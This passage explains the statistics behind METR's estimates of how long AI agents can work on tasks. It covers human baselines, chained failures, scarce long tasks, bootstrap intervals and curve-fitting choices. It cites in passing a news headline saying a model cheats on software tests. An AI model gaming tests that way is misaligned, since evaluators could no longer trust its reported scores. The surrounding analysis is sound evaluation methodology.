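METR doubts that these success rates measure what people can do, because its pay scheme rewarded giving up. Rein also told Filan that a failure carries much less information than a success, which at least proves that someone can do the work in that time. A person may fail because they have never used the one tool the task depends on, or because the computer setup broke.

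The post acknowledges that the baselines are weak and repeats its projection assuming more reliable people. If they succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks, AI overtakes them at every task length in September 2026; if they succeed on 80%, it does so in April 2027. The dates are only seven months apart, but both depend on extending the human curve far beyond the eight hours METR paid for, and on a growth curve whose statistical support varies with the models included. Human success rates are the right comparison for judging whether AI matches people at two-week projects, but they would have to come from people with a good reason to finish.

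### Is it one task or eighty?

Under METR's rule about separate short problems, eighty unrelated one-hour repairs to the shop's software would not count as an 80-hour task. The currency project does count, because eighty programmers couldn't each do a piece of it independently. Whoever writes the refund code has to know how the shop records payments, and that depends on how it stores prices.

When later work depends on earlier work, a project can fail in more ways. Suppose the project has ten one-day stages, and an AI must get every stage right, with independent failures and no chance to repair mistakes. Its chance of finishing is its chance at one stage raised to the tenth power. To finish half the time, it needs a 93.3% chance at each stage, since 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. With an 80% chance at each stage, it would finish 11% of the time. If the project instead has eighty one-hour steps, the AI needs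 a 99.1% chance at each step to finish half the time.

These figures change a lot if the assumptions are wrong. For example, if the AI notices a failed stage and retries it once, again with an 80% chance of success, its success rate per stage rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing the project rises from 11% to 66%.

Whether the AI's failures at different stages are independent matters nearly as much. Suppose the AI passes every stage in half of all such projects, and passes each stage 60% of the time in the other half. It still averages 80% per stage, but it completes all of the easy projects and almost none of the hard ones, so it finishes about 50% overall. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks suggest that failures often cluster this way.

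METR's fitted curve, which doesn't assume a chain of stages, falls more slowly than the success rate of a simple chain. With the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier examples, an AI that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks would succeed on 35% of 80-hour tasks, about three times the rate the chain predicts.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether long tasks are harder than their parts combined. The paper, from the technology company Tencent, reviews other people's results but reports no new experiment. A tester divides a project into stages that can be checked separately. The AI attempts each stage from a prepared starting point, with all earlier work complete and correct. The tester multiplies the success rates to predict how often the AI will complete the whole project, then compares that prediction with how often it does so from start to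 finish.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a job made up of four repairs. If an AI succeeds at each repair 80% of the time, it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the ordinary accumulation of errors can't explain the shortfall. They call the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate the horizon residual. Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero would mean that the whole job is exactly as hard as its stages imply. A negative residual would mean that the AI does better on the whole job than the stages imply, perhaps because it recovers from mistakes.

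A positive residual could have several causes. The AI's own earlier mistakes may still be in the code, the growing record of its work may distract it, or it may have lost track of the goal. To find out which, a tester would have to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the record but leaving the code alone.

ChainSWE, a test of 304 software faults arranged in 100 chains, provides the review's best evidence that earlier work can make later work harder. AI systems fixed 58.9% of faults on average when they began each one with correct code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. These rates count each fault separately, so the drop isn't just the lower chance of fixing every fault in a chain. In one setting, the systems failed 663 times on later faults in a chain, and 318 of those failures were on faults that the same systems could fix when they started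 with correct code.

SWE-Milestone found an even larger gap. On 98 steps in the development of seven software projects, AI systems scored roughly 80% or more when they attempted the steps separately, but the best score for working continuously on the same code was 38%. Peng and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because part of the gap may be the ordinary accumulation of errors, and nobody has multiplied the separate scores along the steps that depend on each other to check. They found no study that had carried out their full procedure.

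Peng and colleagues distinguish the amount of work from the depth of dependence, and want test designers to report both the number of stages and the longest chain of stages that build on one another. The distinction matters for human time too. Two programmers might each do two weeks' work, or 80 hours, one on hundreds of small, independent changes and the other on the currency project. If an AI makes a mistake in one of the small changes, it has one mistake to fix, but a mistake in how the shop stores prices can spoil everything built on it.

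Both numbers depend on the tester's choices, however. One tester might treat refunds as part of payments and count nine stages where another counts ten. Dividing up the project also gives away some of the answer. Part of the 80 hours goes to working out that the shop should store a currency with every price before anyone touches the checkout, and an AI that receives the project stage by stage doesn't have to work this out. The prepared starting points are also built from the tester's own solution, so if the AI stores prices in a different but equally good way, the next starting point won't fit its work.

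### Does the programmer work alone?

The shop's programmer will have questions, such as which exchange rate applies when a customer returns a coat bought last month in dollars, and whether the accountant wants sales in euros or in the original currency. The owner may not have thought about these questions, and may change her mind once she sees the first version.

According to Kwa and colleagues, the instructions for METR's tasks usually run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, with files to start from. No task involves working with or against anyone else, and little changes unless the person or AI doing the task changes it.

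A test designer could settle the questions about refunds and reports in advance, but the programmer's two weeks include answering them. Rein told Filan about a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because programs score them and the instructions explain what to do. Rein said that much of the challenge in real work is figuring out what to do.

In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa asks what it would mean for an AI to have a three-year horizon. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the person's whole job with no feedback. Kwa thinks there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with a human.

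Even for a two-week task, the time a person needs depends on how much they can talk to other people. A programmer who can see the project's owner every morning may need 80 hours. One who gets a single page of instructions may need 120, or may finish in 70 and build the wrong thing. METR could time either programmer, but it would be harder to time someone working for three years without talking to a colleague, a customer or a manager, since hardly anyone works that way. If a three-year horizon means three years of independent work, there may be no human time to compare the AI with.

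### Can time measure difficulty at all?

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay from 2025, questions whether hours are a sensible unit for difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. By that measure, Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. The essay argues that there is no reason to expect time to put all kinds of difficulty on one scale, such as the physical labor of digging a canal across Mexico by hand and the personal difficulty of talking Vladimir Putin into ending a war. Its author also can't think of any useful sense in which Isaac Newton's unusual productivity came from a longer time horizon.

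One reader of the essay replies that AI minds have different limits from human ones, so a measure could be useful for AI without explaining differences between people. Another compares time horizons to AI scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers make it larger. Those laws have been useful without a proof from first principles, and the METR paper likewise mostly defends an observed trend. The essay's author broadly agrees, but thinks that the evidence for scaling laws is stronger and that it is unclear how much even those laws help predict when particular abilities will arrive.

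Shannon's case also shows why human time is hard to define for discoveries. METR can ask several people to build currency support and average their times, but nobody can repeat the discovery of information theory, because anyone who tries today can look it up. As one commenter points out, people don't know how hard a problem is until someone has solved it, and even then the solver may have missed an easier way.

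METR's claim is narrower than the one the Amundsen example counts against. Kwa and colleagues say that a time horizon always refers to a particular kind of work and worker. Within their collection of mostly software tasks, AI success falls fairly regularly as the time people need rises. But this doesn't make an 80-hour software project comparable with 80 hours of other work. According to METR's note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because it sees poorly.

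Even in software, the time a task takes people doesn't always predict whether AI will succeed at it. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test uses real freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should be a fair guide to how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and the AI's success, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Tasks that take ten times as long also aren't always harder by the same amount. Fithian reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also flattens or jumps somewhere between 10 and 100 hours, METR would need many more long tasks to find out where.

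The essay also complains that tests contain only problems whose solutions someone knows how to recognize. Such problems tend to be easier than those where nobody yet knows what an answer would look like. The currency project is mostly the first kind, because a tester can check whether a refund arrives in the right currency. A two-week attempt to find out why the shop's customers leave without buying anything would be much harder to score, and METR's methods would be little help in estimating its length.

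### Making the 80 hours mean something

Two weeks can mean 80 working hours or 336 calendar hours. In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, since people can't work around the clock. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives people a 3% chance of success on a one-month task, and that figure seems to be based on a calendar month. A curve with 50% success at an hour and a half and 22% at 16 hours is still at about 7% at 167 hours, and falls to between 3% and 4% only at around 720 hours, the length of 30 full days. If the post does use calendar months, its one-month task is more than four times as long as METR's.

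Calendar time also includes waiting. If the shop's bank takes nine days to approve payments in dollars, a project that needs ten hours of work can take two weeks. An AI that completes the project has done ten hours of human work.

The standard of success matters because the programmer has to know when to stop. If METR treated the shop project like a RE-Bench problem, it would give several programmers 80 hours each to build the best currency support they could, and an AI would succeed by matching their average score. Nobody would have to estimate the length of the task. But a typical programmer would fall short of the average about half the time, so an AI that failed this test might still have built a shop that can take dollars.

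There also needs to be a rule about what help the person can use, especially help from AI. HCAST and RE-Bench treated AI help differently. A programmer who lets an AI write most of the currency code might finish in 30 hours, and the project's measured length would then fall every time AI improved.

A usable description of the project might read as follows. A professional programmer with about five years' experience, who has never seen the shop's code, works on it alone and without AI tools, and can ask the owner questions once a day. She needs 80 working hours to produce a version that passes a fixed set of tests and that the shop's own programmer would accept. If the shop's own programmer does the job instead, or the owner stops answering questions, someone has to time the job again.

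## How does a shortage of long tasks make the estimates noisy?

A time horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. Tasks that take people equally long can be easy or hard for an AI, so if METR had written different 20-hour tasks, the same AI would probably have solved more or fewer of them. This sampling error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or more.

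### Five tasks of 20 hours

In a simplified example, an AI attempts five tasks once each, all of which take a person 20 hours, and solves three. It has solved 60% of these five, but its success rate on 20-hour tasks in general could be quite different. If the true rate were only 30%, the AI would still solve three or more out of five about 16% of the time.

If an AI solves three out of five tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. These are the rates reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were at the bottom of this range, the AI would solve three or more of the five tasks only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, it would solve three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

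METR's formula turns each success rate into a 50% horizon. With b, the steepness of the curve, at 0.6 as before:

| Success rate on 20-hour tasks | Log-odds | Doublings from 20 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% (lower limit) | −1.76 | −2.9 | 2.6 hours |
| 60% (observed) | 0.41 | 0.7 | 32 hours |
| 94.7% (upper limit) | 2.89 | 4.8 | 560 hours |

On this evidence alone, the AI might have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a morning, or one that takes more than three months.

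If the AI solves all five tasks, the lower limit on its success rate is about 48%, which puts its horizon at 18 hours or more. The upper limit is 100%, so these tasks set no upper limit on the horizon.

Adding tasks narrows the estimate slowly. If the AI solved 18 of 30 tasks, again 60%, the interval for its success rate would be 41% to 77% and its horizon would lie between 13 and 83 hours. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of doublings between the horizon's two limits takes four times as many tasks. The invented budget of $2.28 million paid for timing people on thirty 80-hour tasks. If an AI solved 18 of those, its horizon would lie between 52 and 330 hours.

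### What shorter tasks add

METR also uses shorter tasks to estimate a horizon. Suppose the same AI attempts 20 tasks of 2.5 hours and solves 18. With b at 0.6, a 90% success rate at 2.5 hours also gives an estimated horizon of about 32 hours. On their own, these 20 results are compatible with any horizon from 6 to 400 hours, but combining them with the results from the five long tasks narrows the range to roughly 10 to 140 hours.

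That is a big improvement on 2.6 to 560 hours, but it holds only if the curve is right. The 2.5-hour tasks show how the AI does at 2.5 hours, and the formula extrapolates from there. The same 90% would give a horizon of 11 hours if b were 1 and 110 hours if b were 0.4.

METR estimates b from the data instead of assuming it, but it would need long tasks to check whether success keeps falling at the same rate beyond 30 hours. TH1.1 has no tasks that long, so METR acknowledges that the data don't meaningfully constrain the right-hand end of the curve. Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. This is some support for extending the curve from 2.5 hours to 20, but much weaker support for extending it to 140, because Fithian used the same 228 tasks.

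### Why running the tasks again helps little

Running the same tasks again is cheaper than creating new ones, but it only partly makes up for a shortage of tasks. An AI that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so 40 results from running five tasks eight times each contain much less information than single runs on 40 different tasks.

The amount of information depends on the correlation between runs of the same task. If the correlation is 1, all runs of a task end the same way, and every run after the first is wasted. If it is 0, one run of a task is no better a guide to the next than a run of some other task would be. For k tasks with m runs each and a correlation of r, the results are worth

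k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent observations. With a correlation of 0.7, five tasks run eight times are worth 40 / 5.9, or about 7. The 35 extra runs have added as much information as two more tasks would have, and half of that gain came from the second run of each task. A hundred runs per task would only raise the total to 7.1.

The correlation of 0.7 between runs is an assumption, but GPT-5's results near its horizon imply a similar value. On about two-thirds of those tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded in every run or failed in every run. If it solved each of the remaining tasks in half of its runs, the correlation would be two-thirds.

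METR also has some direct evidence that rerunning the tests changes its estimates little. When it switched to different testing software in January 2026, METR reran five models on the tasks from TH1. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell 7%, from 289 minutes to 270. The largest changes were about a third in either direction, for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new software caused some of that, because GPT-4o did significantly better with the old setup. Even a change of a third is small compared with the error from having few tasks.

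Similar tasks cause the same problem as repeated runs. Ten variations on one 20-hour task would add much less information than ten unrelated 20-hour tasks. The tasks in TH1.1 come from only about 80 families, each with one to 20 tasks.

### How METR calculates its intervals

Ideally METR would write thousands of fresh task suites, measure an AI on each and see how much the horizon varied. It simulates this with the suite it has, using a technique called the bootstrap. Kwa and colleagues apply it at three levels:

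1. METR draws families at random from the suite, as many as the suite contains, and puts each one back after drawing it. Some families therefore come up two or three times and others not at all.
2. Within each family it has drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task, it draws runs in the same way.

METR then recalculates the weights of the families, fits the curve to this made-up suite and records the horizon. It does this 10,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the horizons. The rest span the 95% interval.

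This procedure explains why intervals stretch so far upward when an AI fails few long tasks. Suppose the AI in the example fails two 20-hour tasks, each the only task in its family, in a suite of 80 families. The chance that a sample leaves out both families is (78/80)⁸⁰, or about 13%. In those samples the AI has no failures at 20 hours, so little except the assumed curve limits how long its estimated horizon can be. The upper limit of the interval excludes only the top 2.5% of samples, so samples like these largely determine it.

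The bootstrap treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, but METR didn't choose them randomly. People wrote tasks they thought were suitable, and METR kept those that passed its checks. METR thinks the tasks it added for TH1.1 probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty than the original ones, and it says the update showed how important it is to define what the suite should represent. Resampling the suite 10,000 times won't reveal whether it leans toward work that is easy for AI.

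The intervals also leave out errors in the human times and in the shape of the curve. But they are meant to measure the uncertainty from the selection of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

### The published intervals

METR's intervals were fairly stable until late 2025. One of the method's main authors wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the intervals had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, but were getting worse as the suite approached saturation.

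| AI | Suite | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2.3 | 1.1 to 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 | 5 to 66 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 3.4 or less |

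The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 show that adding long tasks can make the estimate less noisy. Commenting on the TH1 figures, the note's author said he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. When the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The interval shrank from 3.5 doublings to 2.1. The square-root rule predicts that the additional long tasks alone would shrink it to about 2.4, so the rule is roughly right here. The other tasks that METR added may account for the remaining difference.

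The improvement didn't last, because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1 as well. Lee reports that by April 2026 its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The suite had no task even half as long as that upper limit.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. A correction later lowered the estimate to 12 hours.

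### Why measurements above 16 hours are unreliable

METR introduced its 16-hour warning on May 8, 2026, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours.

By the formula, the suite's five tasks of that length do little to distinguish AIs of different ability. If all five are treated as 20-hour tasks and b is 0.6, an AI with a 16-hour horizon should solve 2.3 of them on average, and an AI with a 64-hour horizon should solve 3.7. A fourfold difference in horizon therefore changes the expected score by less than one and a half tasks. The suite also has no tasks that the weaker AI would reliably fail, since it should succeed on about 37% of tasks even at 30 hours, the maximum length.

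The estimates don't suddenly become unreliable at 16 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was below 16 hours, but its interval was wider than the one for Mythos Preview. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower limit, compared with 6.5 times for Mythos Preview.

The more capable model may have the narrower interval because its fitted curve is steeper. With b at 1 instead of 0.6, three successes on five 20-hour tasks would give a range of about 6 to 150 hours instead of 2.6 to 560. If an AI almost never fails short tasks, the fitted curve can be steeper, which narrows the interval without any new results on long tasks. So the narrower interval doesn't show that METR measured Mythos Preview better.

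The interval for Mythos begins at 8.5 hours, below the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Taken separately, the two models' intervals don't rule out that Mythos, the newer model, is no better than Opus 4.6. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that people on X spent a weekend arguing over whether the Mythos result meant that AI was "taking off".

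### Why rankings can be firmer than hours

Comparing two AIs' separate intervals exaggerates the doubt about which is better, because both attempted the same tasks. If METR happened to pick easy 20-hour tasks, both AIs' horizons will be too long, and the error will partly cancel when we compare them. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models.

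Suppose an older and a newer AI each attempt the same twenty 20-hour tasks, once per task. The older AI solves 8 and the newer one 14. Considered separately, with b at 0.6:

| | Solved | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI | 8 of 20 | 12.5 hours | 4 to 39 hours |
| Newer AI | 14 of 20 | 53 hours | 16 to 200 hours |

Test results can show which of two AIs is better even when their intervals overlap, as these do between 16 and 39 hours. Suppose the newer AI solved all eight of the tasks that the older one solved, plus six more. Both AIs got the same result on the other 14 tasks, so only those six help show which AI is better. If the AIs were equally good, each of the six would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all six would favor the same AI is 1 in 32. We can therefore be fairly confident that the newer AI is better at such tasks, even though its horizon might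 be 20 hours or 200.

The ranking is less certain if the AIs have different strengths. The newer AI could also reach 14 by solving nine tasks that the older one failed and failing three that the older one solved. If the two AIs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 15% of the time.

This problem affected the estimate for Opus 4.6. When METR recalculated its horizons without the 34 public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from four RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that involves training a small language model as a chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had never done.

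Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench problems. The model seems particularly good at making programs run faster or score higher, which is what the RE-Bench tasks require. But even if its success was genuine, its lead depended on a handful of tasks. Lee notes that its 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 stays at around six hours without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's lead shrinks from 100% to about 20%.

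METR's note says the error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller" than those for single models, and that there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Lee thinks we know Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but not by how much, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

The growth rate is more certain than any one model's horizon because some of the error is common to all the models. Similarly, if all the human times were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. In the 2025 paper, the 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days, or about 19% in either direction, while the horizons could be off by a factor of two.

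This works less well for AIs that are far apart in ability, because different tasks determine their horizons. GPT-4's horizon is only a few minutes and depends mostly on short tasks, while Opus 4.5's depends much more on long ones. When METR switched to TH1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two suites share 155 tasks, so a completely new suite could have changed the trend more.

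### What a 99% horizon would require

Some work is worth giving to an AI only if the AI almost never fails at it. METR estimates in its note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. TH1.1 has 228 tasks for the entire range from one second to 30 hours. If each band covered a tenfold range, the suite would need five bands and about 1,500 tasks.

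The note doesn't derive the number 300, but it matches a standard calculation. An AI with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of solving 300 independent tasks without a failure. So if an AI solves all 300, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Fifty tasks would be far too few, because an AI that fails 1% of the time would have a 61% chance of solving them all, and one that fails 3% of the time would have a 22% chance.

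The tasks have to be varied because rare failures often come from a particular kind of task. If the AI can't handle dates before 1970, that failure won't show up in a suite without old dates. Similar tasks also add less information than independent ones, just as repeated runs do. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks in the same family, 300 tasks in 30 families of ten would give about as much information as 81 independent tasks.

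Faulty tasks also distort a failure rate this low. If three of the 300 tasks have broken scoring, an AI that really fails 1% of the time would appear to fail about 2%. According to METR's note, far fewer than one task in a hundred should therefore be faulty. TH1 was far from meeting this standard, as it lost 15 of its 170 tasks in revision.

A 99% horizon for long tasks would be even harder to estimate. If b is 0.6, an AI with a 99% horizon of five hours has a 50% horizon of about 1,000 hours, or six working months. Timing three hundred 5-hour tasks would take 1,500 hours if one person completed each task on the first attempt. At $100 an hour, that would cost $150,000, roughly what METR had spent on all its baselines by May 2025.

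METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar speeds. That is plausible, but METR can't test it without a much larger suite of tasks.

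## How much do scoring and modelling choices change the result?

METR's confidence intervals show how far a horizon might move if the suite had different tasks. They don't cover the effects of fitting a different curve, correcting the human times or counting disputed runs another way. These choices mattered less when the best AIs had horizons of an hour or two, because the suite had many tasks both shorter and longer than that, and most sensible curves crossed 50% success at roughly the same task length. The best AIs of 2026 have horizons close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, where few results constrain the curve.

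Any choice that changes a model's score by a few percentage points can also move its horizon by hours. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks overall, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%. Yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and nearly three times o3's.

### A penalty on steep curves

Software fits METR's curve by finding the horizon and steepness that make the AI's actual successes and failures most probable. It measures this with the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gives to the actual results. Statisticians sometimes also use regularization, which subtracts a penalty for extreme parameter values to keep the curve from following chance patterns in the data.

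Until March 3, 2026, METR's software maximized

10 × log-likelihood − steepness²

so a steep curve lost points for being steep, even if it fitted the results better. Alexander Barry of METR, who explained the mistake in a note that month, says there was no good reason to pull the steepness toward zero. METR's fix was to replace the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong AI but lowers that of a weak one. Suppose we know that a strong AI succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks but are unsure of b, the steepness of the curve. If b is 0.6, the AI's 50% horizon is 10.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.1 hours. If b is 0.5, the 50% horizon rises to 12.9 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 1.9 hours. For a weak AI that succeeds on 30% of 15-minute tasks, the same change in b lowers the 50% horizon from 5.6 minutes to 4.6 minutes.

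In METR's real results, the penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs, lowered those of weak ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Older models' 50% horizons changed less, though some of their 80% horizons changed more.

### Failures on very easy tasks

Even without the penalty, METR's curves are probably too flat, because AIs occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. Suppose an AI has a 12-hour horizon and the slope, b, is 0.6. The formula gives it about a 1-in-300 chance of failing a one-minute task. Such a failure lowers the log-likelihood about eight times as much as a failure on a 12-hour task would. With b at 0.4, the chance of failure is about 1 in 45, so the software can improve the fit by flattening the curve. The flatter curve then gives a longer 50% horizon.

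As a test, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because Opus 4.6's was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

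It is hard to defend a measure of ability that goes down when the AI does better. Barry tried several other ways of fitting the results, including:

- giving all AIs the same steepness
- capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task is never a great surprise
- using S-shaped curves that approach 100% more slowly
- averaging the results of tasks of similar length, without assuming any particular curve

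For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's standard curve lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The standard curve therefore tends to make the best AIs look better at long tasks, and less reliable at short ones, than the alternatives do.

To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and checked how well they predicted the results he had left out. Giving every AI's curve the same steepness worked best on both his measures. His figures imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published 12 hours.

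This is good but not conclusive evidence that 12 hours was too high. The test covers tasks of every length, so a method can score best mainly by predicting short tasks well. Using the same steepness for every AI would also hide a real change if newer AIs' success rates fell more slowly with task length than older AIs' did.

### Does difficulty rise in a straight line?

All the curves in METR's standard analysis assume that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks in TH1.1 without this assumption.

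Nguyen and Fithian's first model replaces the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The spline can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can't fall, so longer tasks are never easier on average. All 26 AIs share the same spline. Barry had tried giving each AI its own, without success. Nguyen and Fithian think sharing the spline worked because the results from every AI then help determine its shape.

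Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty. Human time predicts this difficulty through the spline, but a task or its whole family can be easier or harder than its length suggests, and the model estimates by how much from the AIs' results. It also accounts for the similarity between an AI's repeated runs of the same task. These runs all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

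To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both new models predicted more accurately than Barry's shared-steepness curve on all 12 combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks.

Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly models from the GPT-4 era. Their horizons fall in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the reanalysis barely changes estimates of how well today's AIs do on long tasks.

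Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon, which affects how to read the chart. Suppose each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a tenth of a unit between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI with a two-minute horizon that improves by 0.4 units would reach a horizon of about half an hour. The same improvement would take an AI with a five-hour horizon to 6.6 hours. On METR's chart, the first AI would seem to have made ten times as much progress.

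Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line relating difficulty to human time should continue beyond the current limit of 30 hours. If difficulty hardly rose between 30 and 150 hours, a slightly better AI could go from a 30-hour horizon to a 150-hour one, which is more than two doublings. If difficulty rose steeply there, AIs could improve a great deal while their horizons barely moved. The doubling time would change in both cases, even if AI kept improving at the same speed. Checks that assume a straight line wouldn't reveal this, so Nguyen and Fithian want anyone who adds longer tasks to publish a plot of difficulty against human time.

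Their second model also scores each AI's ability without converting difficulty into hours. After they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show relative ability well even where its hours are wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian treat the human times as correct, but for 29% of the tasks these are an expert's estimates rather than timed attempts. Errors in the times could make the spline flatter or steeper than the true relationship.

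### Does the curve create the trend?

*How to game the METR plot* raises a more radical objection, that METR's S-shaped curve may produce the exponential trend almost automatically. Its author still got the trend after estimating horizons from each AI's overall score, ignoring which tasks it had solved and giving every AI's curve the same steepness.

A METR employee replied by fitting straight lines instead, and the trend was still exponential. The employee thought this was because the tasks' lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and AIs' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter had estimated success near each task length using only tasks of about that length, which gave somewhat wider intervals but a similar trend. After this exchange, the post's author leaned toward thinking that METR's choice of curve didn't matter for the trend.

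Human time predicts AI success less well once the very short SWAA tasks are removed. On all the tasks, the logarithm of human time explains 83% of the variation in average success. A commenter on the post found that it explains 51% without the SWAA tasks. One of the method's authors replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this figure. If every task took 47 minutes, for example, length would explain nothing. The slope was almost the same without the short tasks, so there is no sign that they created the relationship. But about half the variation among the longer tasks comes from something other than their length, so the choice of tasks could matter a lot.

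### Wrong human times

An error in how long a task takes people can move the horizon in either direction. The AI in the earlier example solved 18 of 20 tasks of 2.5 hours and three of five tasks rated at 20 hours. Its horizon is still 32 hours when the steepness is also fitted to these results. Suppose one of the five long tasks really takes people five hours. If the AI solved that task, correcting the error lowers the horizon to 21 hours, because it leaves less evidence of success on long tasks. If the AI failed it, the correction raises the horizon to 78 hours.

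Errors that all go the same way do more damage:

| What the five tasks rated at 20 hours really take | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 6 hours |
| 20 hours | 32 hours |
| 80 hours | 175 hours |

Errors this large are plausible. Barry compared METR's estimates with measured times on tasks that were estimated before they were measured. About 20% of the estimates were off from the true length by more than a factor of four. A single baseliner's time was off by more than a factor of three equally often.

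The comparison could only include tasks that someone had completed while being timed, and METR paid people for at most eight hours. It therefore can't show how accurate the estimates are for the longest tasks, most of which nobody has timed. Those estimates could be worse, because an expert estimating 20 hours of work has more chances to overlook something.

Even random errors in task times distort the result when METR relies on the tasks with the longest recorded times, because a disproportionate number of those times are too long. Barry thinks most of them are probably overestimates for this reason, which would make the best AIs' 50% horizons too long. He expects 80% horizons to be too short, because they are more sensitive to tasks that take longer than METR thinks.

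His simplest check was to treat every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, and some horizons stayed above eight hours. A few long tasks with wildly exaggerated time estimates therefore can't explain the long horizons, although this check wouldn't correct a task rated at six hours that really takes two.

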